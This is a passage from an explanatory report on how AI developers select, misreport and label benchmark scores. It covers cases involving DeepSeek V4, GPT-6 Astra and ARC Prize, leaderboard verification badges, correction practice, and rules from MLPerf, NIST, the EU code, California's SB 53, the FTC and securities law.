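A developer can also mislead readers by choosing which accurate scores to publish. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the gap between their scores varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one model's developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes its eight best comparisons, that model will appear to lead by about 4.6 points on average. Independent reruns of those eight benchmarks would confirm the scores that reflect real strengths, but the impression that the model is better overall would still be wrong.

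Developers are largely free to choose which benchmarks they highlight. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Some of this variety is to be expected, since an image model and a coding model need different tests. The study also covered only announcements, not the longer model cards, where developers may publish less flattering results.

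DeepSeek V4 Pro shows what selection can do. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI tested it in April 2026 on a set of benchmarks that it had committed to in advance, and found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's results for V4 and Opus 4.6 show where the difference arises:

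| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (translating programs, unpublished) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (puzzles) | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's report did not include the last three benchmarks. CAISI estimated V4's cybersecurity score from a sample of the tasks. The cybersecurity benchmark is also public, so V4's weakness on it suggests that leaked questions are not the whole explanation. The model may be worse at long agentic tasks than at answering questions.

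CAISI's conclusion also depends on its choice of tests. It gives cybersecurity the same weight as mathematics, and a customer who needs only mathematics would rank V4 higher. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI measured it at 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and found it significantly behind even Opus 4.6. The individual scores that CAISI reproduced were accurate, but the claimed ranking did not hold on a test that Z.ai could not have prepared for. Similarly, Kimi K2 Thinking came within half a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a public knowledge test, but trailed it by 33 points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. To forecast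 a model's overall standing, a reader should therefore check which kinds of task the developer left out of its table and which benchmarks it has dropped since its last launch.

### Opus 5 and the Witness puzzles

Private questions protect a test against memorised answers, but not against training on the same type of puzzle. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the score. But Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. The Decoder raises this possibility but has no evidence that Anthropic did so.

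A test in a different, undisclosed format can help show whether a model's gain is general. If Opus 5 had become better at working out unfamiliar rules in general, it should also lead on other puzzle games, but if it had mainly learned ARC-AGI-3's kind of game, its lead should shrink on them. Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3 on Witness, Ning's private set of puzzle games, although its ARC-AGI-3 score was well above the one reported for Fable-class models. The two benchmarks use different scales, so the change in ranking is more informative than the difference in points.

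Two of the Witness games support the same conclusion. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common puzzle mechanics, before its first move. It did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on another, which combined rules in a less familiar way. Kamradt objected that one bad game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3.

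Most likely, part of the gain is general and part is specific to the format. ARC Prize's 30.2% remains a sound measurement of performance on ARC-AGI-3, but a buyer with unfamiliar tasks should expect a smaller improvement. In Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, models must find the best move in 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. This benchmark takes the precaution further by hiding even the name of the game, so a developer cannot easily prepare for it.

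### Which decisions can wait

An unchecked score is enough to base a decision on if every score in the forecast range would lead to the same decision. A buyer who needs at least 80% on GPQA Diamond can accept a reported 90%, because the bottom of the range is 86%. But the buyer can't tell from that score whether the model beats a rival with a verified 89%, which falls inside the range. On an agentic benchmark, where the range is wider, a reported 60% doesn't show that a model will reach a required 50%.

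Dec isions that are easy to reverse can also go ahead before anyone has checked the score. A company can use reported scores to choose three or four models for a trial, then run them on its own work. A trial of 50 tasks would have a standard error of about 7 points, so it could reveal a large shortfall but not separate two similar models. A long contract, a claim that a model has set a record, or a forecast of AI progress based on one surprising score should wait for an independent result.

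Safety decisions need particular care because a low score on a test of dangerous abilities can favour the developer, so the reported figure may be closer to a lower bound. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% on the cybersecurity test describes what customers can buy, but an official assessing what the model could do if someone stole it or removed its limits needs the 11.5% figure. Until an outsider has tested the model, the official should plan for a higher score than the one reported.

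## Publishing a score that nobody has verified

When an editor publishes an unchecked score, readers need a provenance label, a note beside the score showing who measured it and whether anyone has checked it. The main leaderboards handle such scores very differently, and even "verified" has several meanings.

### Four ways to display a score

ARC Prize lists only the scores it has checked on its main table, the Verified Leaderboard. It puts outside submissions on a separate Community Leaderboard after a light review, and verifies them only if the result seems extraordinary. Developers may show the ARC Prize Verified badge only beside a verified score. ARC Prize introduced the badge because self-reported scores differed too much in their data and prompts for a fair comparison. People can still publish unverified results on the public tasks, but ARC Prize asks them to state which data they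 used, how they tested and that it has not verified the result.

This policy makes the main table easy to trust, but it leaves out models that ARC Prize cannot or will not test. Readers still need the footnotes, because ARC Prize marks some results as "preview", meaning they are unofficial and may come from incomplete tests, and it notes that one ARC-AGI-2 score is an estimate from partial results. The badge also doesn't show the test conditions, so GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are both marked as verified.

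Epoch AI accepts more scores and sorts them by origin. Its capabilities index uses 59 benchmarks, of which it runs 13 itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. Most of those 14 are older tests, such as HellaSwag and MMLU, so they probably matter little for the newest models. Readers get much wider coverage this way and can see which scores deserve more doubt. But some outside leaderboards accept results from developers, so a score taken from one may still be the developer's own measurement.

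Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, lets anyone add a benchmark score for a model. Its *Community Evals* (2026) explains that model cards, papers and evaluation sites were giving different results, with no common record. Developers now store scores in a file alongside the model, and other users can propose additions. Both the developers' scores and the proposed ones appear on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard, and an edit history records the changes.

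According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a "community" badge marks a proposed score that the model's owner has not accepted, and a "source" badge links to logs or another publication. A "verified" badge means that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with the evaluation program Inspect. Contributors have to supply only the benchmark, the task and the score. The date, the source and any notes on the set-up are optional, so a score can appear with almost nothing to help a reader interpret it.

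This open system can collect far more results than one organisation could measure, but it also lets interested parties remove them. On Hugging Face, a model's developer can close a disputed proposal, which takes the score off the page. An independent evaluator's low score could therefore disappear because the developer objected to it, and readers would have to search the history to find out. A benchmark's maintainer can also hide a model, which moves the models below it up the ranking.

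The "verified" badge also means something different on each site. At ARC Prize, it means that the maintainer ran the model on unpublished tasks. At Hugging Face, it depends on where and how the test ran, so a developer could apparently earn it for its own model. Yet Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes the matching field in its data feed as showing whether someone has "independently verified" the result. Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues described, gives a check mark to results that an organisation submits through its own account, so a score that only the developer has measured can count as verified. Its *Get a verified checkmark* calls the mark a signal that the numbers come straight from the source. An editor who copies a score from one of these sites should replace the badge with a plain description, such as "ARC Prize ran this test" or "the developer submitted this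 score".

### Artificial Analysis's estimates

Artificial Analysis has sometimes published an index score for a model before testing it, labeling the score "Estimate (independent evaluation forthcoming)". This gives readers a rough idea of how a new model compares with others, but people can keep citing the estimate after the label is gone.

An analyst who used the index to study trends in AI noticed that many of the estimates were for older models, and could not tell how Artificial Analysis had produced them. The company's API, which supplied the data, did not clearly label the estimates, so the analysis mixed them with measurements. The analyst disclosed this, but YafahEdelman objected in the discussion below the post that it deserved more attention, because the early part of the trend lines came from an unknown source. The analyst replied that the estimates looked reasonable and that the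 results were similar for models released since July 2024, most of which Artificial Analysis had tested. That is a good defence of the overall trend, but it doesn't help someone who needs the score of one older model.

Artificial Analysis appears to have kept the practice. Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of model designs, copies the company's total score for each model. He explains in his November notes that he records an estimate if the company's page shows one while an evaluation is pending.

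Artificial Analysis doesn't appear to have explained publicly how it makes these estimates. It publishes the weights of the nine tests in its index, but nobody can calculate a weighted average if some scores are missing. The company might fill the gaps with developers' scores, with results from an earlier version of the index or with the scores of similar models. The first method would carry over any exaggeration by the developer, and the second could miss a weakness on newly added tests. Until the company explains its method, an editor should not rank an estimate among measured scores.

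It is also unclear whether Artificial Analysis has fixed its data feed. The sample record in *The model intelligence API* gives Claude Opus 5.5 an index score of 59.1 and has no field for the score's origin, though the full record may have one. The API's terms require anyone who displays the data to credit the company, so if an estimate passes through the feed without its label, it will look like something Artificial Analysis measured.

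For some narrower indexes, Artificial Analysis follows a safer rule and leaves the score empty if any component is missing. Hugging Face's feed includes each score's source and verification status. A publisher could go further and put measurements and estimates in separate fields. A program that looked up the measured score of an untested model would then get a blank, and an analyst who had never read the documentation would notice the gap instead of using an estimate by mistake.

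### How a caveat disappears in retelling

The misreported comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol began in a table in OpenAI's launch post. One row lists Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it ran Astra with its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". It doesn't mention that the other two scores came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, or that Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. When someone copies the row as plain text, the footnote mark also runs into the next score and turns Sol's 7.8% into 17.8%.

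TNW's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) repeated the two scores the day after the launch but left out the caveat that mattered, which was the harness. The article warned that all the numbers came from OpenAI and that nobody had independently reproduced them. That warning was wrong for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize had run the test itself.

Two days later, TNW acknowledged the mistake in a new article and gave the like-for-like comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%. That reduces Astra's lead from 92 points to 55, which is still very large. But in late November the original article still had the old comparison and no correction note, so anyone who found it through a search would have repeated the error.

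TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also compared scores without giving the conditions, setting Astra's 99.9% against an average human tester's 48%. OpenAI estimated the 48% itself from records of the public games, whereas Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize considers easier.

Other writers reported the test conditions with the scores. In a headline for R&D World, Buntz (2026) gave 62.7% first and then described Astra's result with a custom adapter as near-perfect. Willison gave both scores with their harnesses and costs, and described OpenAI's other benchmarks as self-reported.

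OpenAI may have had a fairer figure for Sol. On the forum Hacker News, a reader called intenex quoted the company as estimating that Sol would score about 30% with Astra's harness. The footnote in the launch post doesn't include this estimate. The reader suspected OpenAI kept 7.8% in the table because correcting Sol's score would have meant raising Opus 5's too. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI could have printed "about 30%, estimated" beside the 7.8%.

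People who repeat a result tend to copy the headline or table row without the footnotes, so an editor should put the condition in the same cell or sentence as the score, for example "99.9% (Provider Adapter)". Scores from different harnesses belong in separate columns, with a blank where nobody has run the test. ARC Prize promised to label both kinds of result this way, but its November results table did not name the harness.

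### Wording the uncertainty

"Unverified" is a useful warning, and MLPerf, a benchmark of AI hardware, makes it compulsory for results it has not reviewed. But by itself the word doesn't tell readers whether anyone tried to check the score. A fuller note contains four separate statements:

1. Who measured the score.
2. Under what conditions, including the model version, the harness, the reasoning level and the treatment of refusals, for which Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5.
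3. Whether the publisher has tried to check it, and what happened.
4. What the publisher expects a check to find, and why.

The first three are facts, and the fourth is a forecast. Glazer separated the third from the fourth when he said that he believed OpenAI's o3 score but that Epoch AI could not yet vouch for it. The forecast should have its own date and should never replace the reported number in the score column. If there are no comparable cases to base it on, the publisher can write "we have no basis for a forecast".

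Suppose a developer reports 72% on a coding benchmark with 200 tasks, from one run at maximum effort with its own harness. The wordings below cover four situations:

| Situation | Weak wording | Improved wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested it | "The model scores 72% (unverified)." | "The developer measured 72% in one run at maximum effort with its own harness. We have not tried to check this. Based on past gaps on similar benchmarks, we expect a result between about 50% and 72%." |
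| Something blocks the test | "The developer would not let us verify its score." | "The developer measured 72% in one run at maximum effort with its own harness. We asked to test the model on May 4, but the developer stores prompts for 30 days and our tasks must stay private. We still expect a result between about 50% and 72%." |
| The reproduction failed | "We could not verify the developer's claim." | "The developer measured 72% at maximum effort with its own harness. We measured 58% on the same tasks and at the same effort with ours. The gap is too large for chance, and we don't know its cause. We expect another run with our harness to give about 58%, but can't predict the result with the developer's." |
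| The reproduction was partial | "We partly confirmed the score." | "The developer measured 72% on 200 tasks at maximum effort. We ran a random 60 of them with the developer's harness and settings, and the model solved 41, or 68%. We expect a full run to give between about 57% and 80%." |

The range in the first two rows comes from the gaps of 8 to 21 points on hard benchmarks, extended upward to allow for an accurate report. In the third row, the standard error of the difference is at most about 4.7 points, so the 14-point gap is about three standard errors. In the last row, the standard error with 60 tasks is 6 points, so the result is consistent with both 72% and a score well below it. Calling it "partly confirmed" would hide that uncertainty.

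Some common verbs also suggest more than the evidence supports. "Achieved" makes a developer's score sound settled, while "claimed" can sound like an accusation. "Reported" avoids both problems. "Could not reproduce" can mean that a rerun gave a different result or that nobody was able to attempt one, so an editor should say which. The weak wording for a blocked test also implies a motive. ARC Prize declined to test Fable 5 when Anthropic's storage rule conflicted with ARC Prize's privacy rule, and neither rule was evidence of how well the model would have scored.

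A leaderboard row has no room for the full four-sentence note. It can show a short label that links to the note, such as "72%, developer's test, not checked", as long as the downloadable data also includes the label.

### Indices that mix measured and reported scores

A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number, so a single unverified score can be hard to notice. Suppose a coding test makes up 15% of an index, the largest share of any test in Artificial Analysis's current index. An evaluator has measured Models A and B on all the other tests, but Model A's coding score comes from its developer.

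| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other tests (85%) | 60.0, measured | 61.0, measured |
| Coding test (15%) | 80.0, reported by the developer | 65.0, measured |
| Index with the coding test | 63.0 | 61.6 |
| Index without the coding test | 60.0 | 61.0 |

Model A leads Model B by 1.4 points with the coding test and trails by 1 point without it. The publisher should leave the coding test out of the second index for both models. Comparing A's 60.0 with B's 61.6 would remove A's coding result but keep B's, which is good and raises its score.

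A may really be stronger at coding, so leaving the test out doesn't prove that B is better. A third useful figure is therefore the size of the error that would change the ranking. If a component has weight *w* and the model leads by *L* points, the lead disappears when the component's score is *L*/*w* points too high. Here that is 1.4/0.15, or 9.3 points. A note could read, "Model A ranks first if its true coding score is above 70.7%. Only its developer has measured that score." Past gaps on hard benchmarks have been that large, so this lead is uncertain.

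Many real leads are smaller. Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, as quoted in OpenAI's launch post. A 2-point error in a component weighted at 15% would be enough to erase that 0.3-point lead.

The publisher of an index can best calculate both versions, because outsiders may not have the exact inputs. Raschka could not always reproduce Artificial Analysis's total from the scores on its pages, partly because the company freezes one component when it adds a model and may later update the published figure.

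Epoch AI's index can include more AI models because it doesn't require them all to have taken the same tests. It uses a statistical model to place the available scores on a common scale, and excludes any AI model with fewer than four. If a model has only four scores and its developer supplied one of them, that score can have a large influence on the model's ranking. Epoch AI also takes each model's best result across reasoning levels and providers, which favours models tested at many settings.

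Some index components are adjusted scores rather than raw measurements or developers' claims. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the original FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, so it rescaled the old scores for its index to count 57% as full marks. A model that scored 30% is therefore treated as having scored about 53%. The adjustment is reasonable, but anyone who shows the 53% should label it as adjusted and give the original score beside it.

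### Updates and corrections

Every published score needs a date and a benchmark version. Artificial Analysis went through nine versions of its index between January and November 2026. Astra's launch score came from version 4.1.1, which version 4.2 replaced the next day. The company's version history explains many of the changes. For example, the company raised the time limit on one coding test from 60 to 300 seconds and regraded the results, because slow but correct programs had failed under the old limit.

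Raschka is strict about old data in his gallery. If a model has no score on version 5.0 of the index, he enters "N/A" and keeps any score from the previous version in a separate field. If an update fails partway, his software stops before writing anything, so old results cannot remain in a table with a new date. These rules leave many gaps, and only 15 of the 110 models in his November 2 snapshot had a version 5.0 total.

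OpenAI's launch post shows why corrections should be visible. Forlini could trace the changes only because an internet archive had saved several copies during the afternoon. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped and partly recovered by the next day, then later returned to its original 87.8%. A reader who saw only the last version would not know that it had changed. TNW reports that two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark went up, so not every revision helped OpenAI. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which works on AI data and evaluation, told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch and suggested that companies should have to explain what they changed.

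OpenAI eventually did this for one result, Sol's disputed score on a cybersecurity test. The table again shows 5.5%, and a footnote gives 11.5% as the score with fewer limits. In the footnote, OpenAI attributes the lower score to a cap of 300 turns, which it says ordinary customers using maximum effort would not face. But OpenAI had told Forlini something different, that customers could not buy the reasoning level behind the 11.5%. Both explanations may be true, but a dated note with the old score, the new score and the full reason would have let readers judge.

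The publisher should post a correction on the page that contained the error and update the data feed at the same time. The correction might read, "September 6: We compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%." It should include the old figures so that anyone who has quoted them can recognise the mistake. If the publisher knows that other sites have copied the score, it should tell them about the correction.

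The same applies when a publisher withdraws a score. If ARC Prize finds that someone has manipulated a result, its policy allows it to remove the score and publicly declare it invalid. If a publisher silently hides an entry and renumbers the rest, readers can't tell whether the model failed a check, lost a dispute or was never tested.

An editor who labels a score "evaluation pending" should also set a date to review the label. ARC Prize's 30-day limit for publishing its own results is a reasonable starting point. If the test hasn't happened by then, the editor should find out why and either set a new date or replace "pending" with "not tested" and the reason. The developer's score can stay on the page, outside the ranking of measured scores. Its age is not evidence that it is accurate, and neither is the lack of a challenge if nobody else could run the test.

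Without a review date, readers can be left waiting for announced evaluations, as they were with Artificial Analysis's estimates for older models and Epoch AI's planned holdout test of o3. An entry for o3 could now read, "OpenAI reported 25% in December 2024 for a version it did not release. Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released version in April 2025. It planned a test on held-out problems but does not appear to have published a result."

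## Rules and duties that govern benchmark claims

Most publishers decide for themselves whether and how to label an unchecked AI score. MLCommons, an industry association, requires a label on unchecked results from its MLPerf benchmarks, which measure how fast computer systems train or run AI models. Hardware companies quote MLPerf results in their marketing, much as AI developers quote test scores at a launch.

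### The MLPerf rules

A company can run an MLPerf benchmark itself and publish the result without review. But MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require it to put the word "unverified" next to each score and add the footnote "Result not verified by MLCommons Association." The main text, table or figure must also name the company, the system and the benchmark version. Footnotes must be clearly legible, and if an image comes with text, the footnote must be in the text.

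MLPerf's rules allow its results to be compared only with compatible MLPerf results. If one result is verified and the other isn't, the comparison must include a footnote that the unverified test may have used methods that break the benchmark's specification. Any difference in version, category or number of chips must appear beside the comparison. Under similar rules, OpenAI could still have announced o3's 25.2% on FrontierMath, but it would have had to label the score as unverified in its chart. The launch table for GPT-6 Astra could not have listed Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without naming the two harnesses.

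MLCommons also controls when results can be published. Companies that submit results for review must wait until the official release date for that version of the benchmark, and everyone else must wait two more weeks. Reviewed results therefore come out before unreviewed ones, the reverse of the usual order at a model launch.

Anyone can report a violation by email. If MLCommons agrees, the company has three business days from the notice to take the material down. MLCommons can also ask for a correction, criticise the company publicly, bar it from future reviews or permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

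These rules get their legal force from trademark law. MLCommons owns the MLPerf name and allows others to use it only for factual statements that follow the guidelines. A trademark owner can sue over uses that are likely to confuse people about who made or endorsed something, so a company that called an unreviewed score "official" would risk a lawsuit. But US courts generally let anyone use a trademark to refer truthfully to the thing it names, so MLCommons would have a weaker case against a company that accurately reported a real score but left out the footnote.

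The threat of a ban may therefore matter more than the threat of a lawsuit, at least to companies that want verified results, but a ban means little to a company that never submits any. Only members and approved test partners can submit results for review, so a small company that is neither has to call its score unverified, however carefully it ran the test.

### AILuminate's ban on unofficial results

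MLCommons is stricter about AILuminate, its safety benchmark for AI systems. Developers can test their systems on a demonstration set and two practice tests, one of which uses the same private grading system as the official test. But MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing these results, even with a warning attached. Companies may share them internally if they label them as unofficial. In public, they can quote only grades that MLCommons has published, and they must give the language, the version and the date they looked up the grade.

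A ban makes more sense for a safety grade than for a speed measurement. A developer can tune its model on the practice prompts until the grade improves, and a buyer might mistake "Very Good" for a safety certificate. But the ban also applies to critics, so a researcher who used the practice test and found that a popular chatbot gave dangerous answers couldn't publish that result under the guidelines. The MLPerf approach, which allows the number with a compulsory label, would let outside critics publish their results.

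### Why model benchmarks rarely have such rules

Many model benchmarks come from academic groups that post the questions online and want them widely used. These groups often have no registered trademark, no members to discipline and no money for lawyers. They also benefit when a large developer includes their benchmark in a launch table, because more people hear about it. If they demanded corrections, the developer might leave their benchmark out of its next launch.

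A maintainer such as ARC Prize can decide who takes its test by keeping the questions private. ARC Prize merely asks people who use its public tasks to say that their scores are unverified. Epoch AI had less control over FrontierMath, most of which OpenAI owned.

A maintainer could adopt the labelling part of MLPerf's rules at little cost by registering the benchmark's name and publishing a one-page policy on its use. It could also refuse to list developers that ignore the policy. That would be a mild penalty for a famous company, but journalists could cite the policy when they ask why a label is missing.

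### Duties on evaluators

An independent evaluator also needs rules, because a "verified" score is only as trustworthy as the organisation behind it. ARC Prize has one of the more detailed published policies:

- **Donors.** ARC Prize names all its donors, including AI companies, and discloses gifts of computing credits.
- **Personal interests.** Staff and board members must disclose shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs at a company whose models ARC Prize tests. They take no part in decisions about testing that company or publishing its results.
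- **Sponsors.** A sponsor can't see unpublished tasks, influence the method, or have a result changed or delayed.
- **Publication.** ARC Prize publishes a result within 30 days of a model's public release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model was already public.
- **Repeated testing.** Developers can't use the evaluations as a development tool, improving a model between one round of feedback and the next.

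The publication rule prevents a developer from hiding a bad result for a model it sells. But for an unreleased model, the 30 days start at public release, so there is no deadline if the developer never releases the model. An evaluator could fix this by also setting a deadline that runs from the day the test ends.

ARC Prize enforces the policy itself. Three outside academics review its methods and advise the board on suspected violations by people who submit results, but no outside body can penalise ARC Prize if it breaks its own rules. ARC Prize also has discretion over which models to test. A sponsor's money might influence that choice without affecting any score, and readers would have trouble noticing.

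An evaluator can recuse an employee who owns shares in a developer, but it can't recuse itself from testing the industry that funds it. A mix of funders helps, because an evaluator that takes money from five competing companies has little reason to favour one of them. All five may still prefer benchmarks that make AI progress look fast. Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI was riskier because a single developer paid for FrontierMath.

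Early access is harder to regulate, because a developer can quietly leave an evaluator off the list for the next launch. The best evidence that an evaluator is independent is that it keeps publishing results the developer dislikes. ARC Prize still tested Astra two months after its dispute with OpenAI over Sol's score. By then it had added a harness with the kind of settings OpenAI wanted, which could be read as giving in to pressure. But it also kept the old harness and published Astra's much lower score on it, which suggests it wasn't just trying to please OpenAI.

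An evaluator can help readers judge by disclosing alongside each result whether the developer provided early access or free credits, and whether the developer saw the result before publication.

### NIST's draft guidance

The official US guidance on benchmark scores is a draft called AI 800-2. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, released it on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST had apparently not published a final version by July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still cited the draft.

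NIST's draft best practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the result. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends giving a confidence interval or standard error with each score and not claiming more than the benchmark tests. The draft also warns that a model with internet access may look up the answers. Princeton researchers who commented on the draft note that it suggests publishing results for individual questions alongside the total, and that it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. With the individual results and the transcripts, an outsider could check much of a developer's claim without rerunning the benchmark.

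AI 800-2 deals mainly with capability, so it covers the usual mathematics and coding scores in a launch post. It is voluntary, but a large customer could make it binding by contract, for example by requiring a standard error and question-level results for every score in a sales document.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the Princeton researchers mainly object that the draft pays too little attention to reliability. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time may always fail the same tasks, which a company can then give to people, or it may fail different tasks each time, so that nobody knows which answers to check. The researchers studied 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. The researchers want evaluators to stop presenting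 a single run as proof that a model can do something reliably.

The International Network, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union, wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators. It recommends that they always grade different models by the same criteria but allows them to adapt the prompts if the aim is to find out the most a model can do. They should record every change they make and its effect on the results. This is a sensible answer to the dispute over Sol's harness, since it permits provider-specific settings as long as the evaluator documents them. However, the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is where an editor with two conflicting scores needs the most help.

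### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets extra obligations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. Developers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they are meeting these obligations. Its Safety and Security chapter lists working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake.

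Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires developers who sign the code to have independent external evaluators test their models. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can avoid this by showing either that its model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies with the code or that it couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. The International Network says Appendix 3 also requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid outside the test conditions.

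These terms apply to tests of systemic risk, so OpenAI could report a FrontierMath score with no outside check and still comply. Ordinary scores matter indirectly, because comparable benchmark performance is part of the case that a model is "similarly safe". A developer may therefore have a reason to report low scores, since a more capable model may be harder to match with a safe predecessor. An official who receives a "similarly safe" claim should check whether the tests were run at low reasoning effort or with a weak harness.

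artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), is binding. It forbids a developer of the most advanced models to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models or about how it manages that risk (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also can't mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

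The definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An inflated score on a mathematics test would almost never qualify, but a misleadingly low score on a test of biological or cyberattack skills could if the developer cited it as evidence that the model was safe.

The law also requires developers to publish a report with each new model. The report must cover basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to include benchmark scores. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law, unlike the EU's code, doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. They must explain any redactions, as far as security and other legitimate concerns allow, and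 keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This would protect a developer whose grading software had a bug that a careful team could have missed. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators added this exemption late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

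### Workado and deceptive advertising

General consumer law covers ordinary scores better than the AI-specific rules do. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. A claim is deceptive, whatever the company intended, if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

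The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this law to an accuracy figure in 2025. Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. If that test contained equal numbers of human and AI texts, guessing would have given 50%. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), Workado had claimed its accuracy applied to all types of text from programs like ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing.

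The FTC's final order forbids Workado to advertise the accuracy of its detectors without "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as the company claims. The commission approved the order on August 28, 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, by the law firm FKKS.

The Workado case is a useful guide for benchmark claims because it was partly about scope. A detector can work well on essays and badly on blog posts, just as a model can do well on public coding problems and badly on a company's own software. But the case is a weak precedent, because Workado settled before any court decided what evidence an AI company needs, and because the claim was about a finished product's accuracy, not a score on a named benchmark. Another law firm, Crowell, concluded in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard of evidence was still developing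 and would probably involve information about how a company had trained and tested its model.

Applied to benchmark scores in advertisements, the same principles suggest the following:

| Score in the advertisement | Strength of a deception case |
|---|---|
| The developer never obtained it | Strong |
| It belongs to a different model from the one on sale, and the advertisement doesn't mention this | Strong if the difference is large |
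| It required a special harness, which only a distant footnote mentions | Uncertain; depends on whether customers can use that harness and would notice the note |
| It is the best of several settings, and the advertisement states this clearly | Weak |
| An outside test with different settings gave a lower score | Weak without other evidence |

The FTC would also have to show that the score mattered to buyers. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. That would help the FTC, but professional buyers often run their own trials, so a company could argue that the score didn't mislead them. Vague boasts are much safer for a developer than numbers. "The most intelligent model in the world" is probably ordinary sales talk, while "97.6% on Tier 4" is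 a factual claim that somebody can test.

### Misleading investors

A benchmark score can also create liability when a company raises money. US securities law forbids false statements of fact and misleading half-truths if a reasonable investor would consider the information important. A start-up whose whole pitch is that its model beats much larger rivals would be at greater risk than an established company with one wrong number in a table of 30.

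Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, requires intent or at least recklessness, so an honest grading mistake wouldn't normally be fraud. It could become fraud if the company discovered the mistake and kept showing investors the old score. But if the registration document a company files before selling shares to the public contains an important false statement, investors who bought those shares can sue the company without proving intent.

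A company that quotes scores in such a document should therefore keep the logs, settings and discarded runs behind each one. An investor can ask who measured the score, whether the model is on sale and whether the company knows of any lower result. The answer to the last question may be the most valuable, because the company's own records could show that a denial is false.

### Ganhotra's audit trail

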